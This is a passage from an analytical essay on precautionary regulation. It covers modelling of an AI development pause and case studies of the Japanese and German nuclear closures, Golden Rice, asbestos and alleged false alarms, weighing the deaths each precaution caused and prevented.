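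Slowing down can also increase the danger, because it keeps each risky system in use for longer. If safety research achieved nothing, cutting research on stronger AI to 7.7 percent of computing power would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Making the company do its research with much older models would raise it by 16.8 points, since most of the extra time would come near the end, when its systems are most dangerous. An early one-year pause would still lower the chance by 4.7 points, because the company would have more computing power when it resumed and would get through the dangerous stages faster.

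The best time to pause depends on whether early safety research remains useful. In the basic scenario, a one-year pause should come at the start. If safety research became three times as productive by the end, and half the early knowledge stopped applying to later systems, the pause should begin after about nine months. That is closer to Bostrom's advice to hurry at first and pause late. However, a company that waits may exceed the monthly ceiling before its pause begins.

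These figures are judgments, as Gan says, and the model assumes that the company obeys and the rival does not react. Many forecasters put the risk far below 75 percent. Gan notes that lowering the risk and the ceiling together leaves the required productivity unchanged. But the risk estimate matters a great deal to a regulator who has already chosen a ceiling. If the ceiling stayed the same and the full-speed risk were 10 percent, the minimum productivity would fall from 57 percent of the assumed level to about 21 percent.

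### What the calculations leave out

Some people hold protected values, which they refuse to trade for any amount of anything else. For someone who thinks no economic gain can justify wiping out a species, the loss from a missed danger is infinite and the threshold for restriction is zero. Representing this view in the threshold formula requires giving up the continuity axiom. A regulator who assigns any finite loss to extinction, however large, has overruled such people.

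The calculations also leave out procedure. They give the same answer whether an agency holds public hearings or decides in secret, and whether or not the people at risk have consented. A utilitarian may regard this as a strength, but the answer is reliable only if whoever supplies the numbers is honest. If the threshold is 1 percent, a company can escape restriction by persuading officials that the chance of danger is 0.9 percent, or that a missed danger is 50 times as bad as a false alarm rather than 99 times. Gollier and colleagues suggest that a precautionary principle might protect society from opportunistic decision-makers whom it cannot monitor well. A fixed rule is harder to manipulate than an estimate, but Gollier and Treich warn in *Precautionary principle* that governments can use precaution as a cover for protectionism or demagogy.

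Public trust affects both the usefulness of evidence and the harm that mistakes cause. People who do not believe official tests will act as if the tests were worthless, and signal detection theory implies that they should then decide only by how bad each kind of error would be. Those who mainly fear the technology will demand a ban and those who mainly want its benefits will demand its release, whatever new tests show. In the driverless-taxi example, most of the extra deaths from faulty software came from the public's later refusal to use safer cars. A regulator can include that reaction in the harm expected from a missed danger, but only by predicting how people would respond to a failure.

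## What past precautionary decisions about technology cost and saved

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused a meltdown at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The public reacted strongly, and within 14 months every reactor in the country had stopped. Economists have since estimated how many people died because of reactor closures in Japan and Germany. Others have made similar estimates for the delay of a genetically modified rice and for late action on asbestos. Each study compares what happened with an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, and most of the disagreement is about that estimate.

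### Japan's reactors

Power companies replaced the lost electricity with imported fossil fuels, and prices rose. In *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) studied whether higher electricity prices led to more deaths in cold weather. Companies needed the government's permission to raise household prices, so prices rose at different times and by different amounts. By the end of 2014, they were up 38 percent in the Tokyo region, which had got 28 percent of its power from nuclear plants, and 14 percent in Okinawa, which had no nuclear plants.

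Neidell and colleagues used monthly data from 21 large Japanese cities for 2007 to 2014. Households cut their electricity use a month or two after a price rise, mostly in winter, and very cold weather killed more people when electricity cost more. The researchers attribute at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 to the higher prices. The cities hold 28 percent of Japan's population, so the same rate across the country would mean over 4,500 deaths.

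This design is fairly strong because electricity prices rose at different times, which makes it possible to separate their effect from that of nationwide changes. The national figure is weaker, since it assumes that people in small towns responded as people in big cities did. Oil prices also rose in these years, and the increase in electricity prices in Okinawa suggests that some of the rise was unrelated to nuclear power. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out any deaths from the extra air pollution.

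The deaths the closures caused are best compared with the deaths they prevented. Neidell and colleagues instead compare their figure with a projection that radiation from the accident will eventually kill 130 people, which closing the other reactors could not change. Officials have linked more than 2,000 further deaths to the evacuation and its hardships. Even with those included in the accident's toll, the closures would have had to avert two more accidents like Fukushima in four years to prevent as many deaths as they caused. If the worst plausible accident would kill 50,000 people, they would have had to remove a 9 percent chance of one.

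A short closure is much easier to defend. Japan had just learned that a tsunami could overwhelm a plant's defences, and inspecting other plants before restarting them had obvious option value. Most of the price increases came between 2012 and 2014, so a year of inspections would probably have caused far fewer deaths. But only two reactors, both at the Ohi plant, restarted before August 2015, and they ran only from July 2012 to September 2013. An expected-value analysis in 2012 could have shown that only a very high accident risk would justify a long closure, though few people would have thought to include deaths from cold homes.

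### Germany's reactors

Germany shut almost half of its nuclear plants immediately after Fukushima and decided to close the rest by 2022. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates how other plants would have run without the closures, using a machine-learning model trained on hourly power plant data. Coal plants and net imports replaced most of the lost electricity. The paper estimates that the phase-out cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it from deaths caused by air pollution.

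In 2019, Jarvis and colleagues had given a higher estimate, about $12 billion a year (roughly €11 billion). An abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) attributes over 70 percent of that cost to 1,100 extra deaths a year, which implies a value of about $7.6 million per death. Some people still quote the 1,100 deaths, but the later cost range from Jarvis and colleagues lies entirely below the $12 billion estimate that accompanied that number.

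Even so, the lower range is hard to justify by the risk of an accident. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years, with two accidents of the worst class, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, ten reactors would have one such accident every 750 years on average. The Japanese government estimated in 2016 that Fukushima would cost about €180 billion, so closing ten reactors would avoid an expected loss of

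$$\frac{€180\text{ billion}}{750}\approx €0.24\text{ billion a year}.$$

This would have to be more than 12 times larger to reach even €3 billion. Two accidents are too few for a reliable rate, and a worse accident is possible, but German reactors were not obviously more dangerous than the world average. The closures also reduced nuclear waste. In the 2019 version of their paper, Jarvis and colleagues found that even the largest estimates of savings on accidents and waste were far below $12 billion.

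The main weakness of the German study is that its death toll is based on estimates of which plants would have run, how far their pollution would have spread and how many people it would have killed. But researchers already knew in 2011 that coal pollution kills people, so expected-value analysis could have improved the decision at the time. Germany could have closed coal plants first and kept the reactors running longer.

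### Golden Rice

Golden Rice contains added genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A can blind children and makes them more likely to die of infections such as measles. Scientists had a prototype in 1999, but *Golden Rice Delay Dashboard* (Olvera, 2026) reports that no country grows the rice commercially today.

The first well-known estimate of the losses from the delay is for India. In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) assumed that farmers could have started planting Golden Rice in 2002 and calculated the loss from waiting ten years. They measured it in disability-adjusted life years, each of which is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. On pessimistic assumptions about how well the rice would work, the total was about 1.4 million years with discounting, or 2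 million without it. The loss in money was only $707 million because they valued a healthy year at $500.

They also asked how much harm the Indian government must have feared for the delay to make sense. Introducing the rice immediately was worth $2.76 billion minus the feared harm. The alternative was to wait for better information, which would arrive after ten years on average and had an even chance of showing that the fear was groundless. At a 3 percent discount rate, waiting was worth

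$$0.5\times 2.76\times\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.03}\approx \$1.07\text{ billion}.$$

Waiting was therefore better only if the feared harm was above about $1.7 billion, or 85 times the cost of introducing the rice. Wesseler and Zilberman treat this figure as a measure of the opposition's power. However, they subtract the whole harm from the value of immediate introduction, although they give it only an even chance of being real. If half is subtracted instead, the threshold doubles to about $3.4 billion. Either figure shows how large a government must have believed the harm could be if it delayed for fear of it. The model does not distinguish such a delay from one caused by the lack of a good variety to plant.

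Olvera's newer estimate covers eleven countries. She calculates that the campaign against the rice, led by Greenpeace, led to the deaths of about 106,000 children between 2006 and 2024, with a range of 71,000 to 141,000. Reason's *Over 100,000 Kids Have Died Due to Greenpeace Blocking Genetically Enhanced Rice* (2026) calls her calculations conservative, and in some ways they are. She excludes children already protected by vitamin A supplements, and she assumes that farmers adopt the rice gradually and that it meets only 19 percent of an Indian child's daily need for vitamin A.

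Other assumptions matter more. India accounts for 79,000 of the deaths, and the table shows the results of her published formula for India when one input changes at a time.

| Input changed | Deaths in India to 2024 |
|---|---|
| None (planting starts in 2009) | 79,000 |
| Planting could have started only in 2014 | 27,000 |
| Planting could have started only in 2019 | 4,400 |
| 13 percent of beta-carotene survives storage instead of 65 percent | 30,000 |
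| The body converts beta-carotene at the general rate for plant foods | 40,000 |

Olvera herself lists the 13 percent as a measurement after ten weeks of storage, so it is not an extreme assumption. Her results also look high compared with other estimates of vitamin A deficiency. In her model, the rice would have prevented about 10,300 deaths in 2021, whereas the Global Burden of Disease study put all deaths from the deficiency that year at around 17,000. For the Philippines, she puts the share of deficient children at 38 percent in 2003 and about 31 percent in 2008, but the national survey found 15.2 percent in 2008.

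The starting date is also central to the dispute over who caused the delay. Stone and Glover (2017), in *Disembedding grain*, point out that breeders at the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines were still struggling to produce a variety that farmers would want. The breeders ran trials of their most promising version from 2011 to 2013, but the best plants yielded less than identical rice without the new genes. As of 2016, nobody had applied to Philippine regulators for approval, according to WashU's *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises*. Activists destroyed one test plot in 2013, but Stone thought this was unlikely to have made much difference.

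Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) replied in *Golden Rice* that breeding took so long because of regulation. Genes inserted into a plant end up in a different place each time, and regulators approve each insertion separately. This made it very expensive to develop many versions at once, so breeders worked through them one at a time and crossed them into local varieties. With lighter rules, they might have found a good version years earlier. Wesseler and Zilberman also note that India, the country in their study, has skilled plant breeders but strong domestic opposition to genetically modified crops.

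This is a good reply to the claim that regulation was irrelevant, but it does not show that 2002 or 2009 was a realistic starting date, because nobody knows how long parallel breeding would have taken. Some of the benefit is also doubtful. Glover, Kim and Stone (2020) observe in *Golden Rice and technology adoption theory* that many families at risk don't grow rice or are unlikely to adopt the varieties that carry the trait.

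The clearest case of precaution stopping Golden Rice came in April 2024, when the Philippine Court of Appeals cited the precautionary principle in revoking the permit for commercial planting. The Philippines had approved planting in 2021, and farmers had begun growing the rice. The case is now before the Supreme Court. By Olvera's figures, Golden Rice would prevent about 130 deaths a year in the Philippines if it replaced all other rice grown there. That is a serious loss if the ban lasts, but it is tiny compared with the headline figure.

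Expected-value reasoning favours permitting golden rice even without an agreed death toll. Food-safety regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States had approved it by 2018, and a permit does not force anyone to plant it. If the rice yields badly or loses its vitamin in storage, farmers and health officials can stop using it with little loss. The years lost to breeding are harder to judge, because the experts who expected a quick release in 2002 did not know how difficult the breeding would be.

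### Asbestos

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) is the best-known collection of cases of the opposite error. It describes 14 hazards that governments were slow to control. David Gee and Morris Greenberg wrote the chapter on asbestos, a fireproof mineral whose dust causes lung disease and cancer. A British factory inspector warned about the dust in 1898. In 1930 a government study found lung scarring in about a quarter of the asbestos workers it examined, and in 1955 Richard Doll reported that men with at least 20 years' exposure had about ten times the usual risk of lung cancer. The European Union did not agree to a full ban until 1999.

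The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. In 1965, a link between asbestos and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, was plausible but unproven. Gee and Greenberg cite a Dutch estimate that a ban that year would have spared about 34,000 people and saved €19 billion in building and compensation costs. Those 34,000 are nearly two thirds of the roughly 52,600 victims the country expected between 1969 and 2030.

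Like the other figures, this one depends on a hypothetical history, in which people obeyed the ban and the substitutes were much safer. Asbestos also protected people from fires, so a full calculation would subtract any lives lost to poorer fireproofing. Still, mesothelioma usually appears decades after exposure and has few other causes, so researchers can attribute these deaths to asbestos much more confidently than they can attribute a winter death to the price of electricity.

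Nobody in 1965 could have known the figure of 34,000. But a regulator who gave the mesothelioma link only a 10 percent chance of being real, and expected a toll of that size if it was, would have expected a ban to spare 3,400 people. The links to lung scarring and lung cancer were already well established. Expected-value analysis could therefore have supported strict controls by 1955 and probably a ban by 1965. In 1898 the evidence justified only cheap measures, such as controlling the dust and recording workers' deaths. Those records would have been very valuable because the disease takes so long to appear.

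### Counting false alarms

Critics of precaution say governments have often restricted things that turned out to be harmless. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 alleged cases for the second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had taken precautionary action that later evidence showed to be unnecessary. Only four cases met this definition: the American campaign against swine flu in 1976, restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on food irradiation, and the response to southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease.

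Hansen and Tickner rejected most of the other cases because the danger was real, the science was unsettled or no government had acted. They also excluded cases where the precaution replaced one risk with another. They concluded that false alarms are rare compared with missed dangers, and that fear of false alarms should not prevent precautionary action.

The review usefully corrects lists of false alarms that include any regulation a critic dislikes, but its conclusion is too strong. Under its criteria, Germany's nuclear phase-out would not be a false alarm, because reactors can melt down, even if closing them killed far more people than it saved. The rule about unsettled science also makes false alarms hard to find. Researchers can eventually count the victims of a dangerous product that stays on sale, but after a ban nobody uses the product and there is less reason to study it, so evidence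 that it was harmless may never arrive.

A low count of false alarms may mean that regulators are waiting for too much evidence. If a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, regulators should act once the chance of danger reaches 10 percent. About nine in ten of their restrictions near that threshold will then turn out to be unnecessary.

The 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign in the United States looks wrong mainly in hindsight. A new strain had infected soldiers at an American army base, and health officials feared a pandemic like the one in 1918. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people, some of whom developed a paralysing illness, but the pandemic never came. If officials had thought there was a 2 percent chance of a pandemic that would kill a million Americans, and that vaccination would halve the deaths, they would have expected to save 10,000 lives. Preparing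 the vaccine was reasonable on those figures. It is less clear that they should have given it to millions of people before the virus had spread beyond the base, instead of stockpiling it and watching for new cases.

### What the record leaves out

None of these collections is a random sample. The European Environment Agency looked for warnings that governments had ignored, and Hansen and Tickner started from accusations of overreaction. Economists studied the nuclear closures because they were large and sudden. Few people write about minor restrictions that did little harm or good. The ratio of missed dangers to false alarms in these collections is therefore almost no evidence of which error regulators make more often.

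The value of a successful precaution against a rare disaster is especially hard to see afterwards. Suppose that closing a reactor removes a 2 percent chance of an accident that would kill 100,000 people, but causes 500 deaths because the replacement power is dirtier or more expensive. The closure saves a net 1,500 lives in expectation. But there is a 98 percent chance that no accident would have happened anyway, in which case a later study based on perfect information about the alternative history would find that the closure killed 500 people and saved no one. The German and Japanese studies therefore can't establish whether the closures were justified just from the fact that the closed reactors would probably have run safely. They also need an estimate of the accident risk, which has to come from other reactors or from engineering models.

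The problem is worse for extinction. Survivors will find no human extinction in their past whether the risk has been high or low, as in the cosmic-ray argument about particle colliders. Even if we ignore this and treat survival as ordinary evidence, it is weak evidence. Humanity would have a 92 percent chance of surviving 80 years if the risk were 0.1 percent a year, and a 45 percent chance if it were 1 percent. Eighty years of survival therefore only about doubles the odds in favour of the lower risk.

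Smaller disasters and near misses are more informative than disasters that kill everyone, because people survive to study them. Investigators can find out how many safeguards failed at Fukushima, or how close a false missile warning came to starting a war, and then estimate how often the remaining safeguards would fail too. This method works only for dangers that give some warning before they kill everyone.
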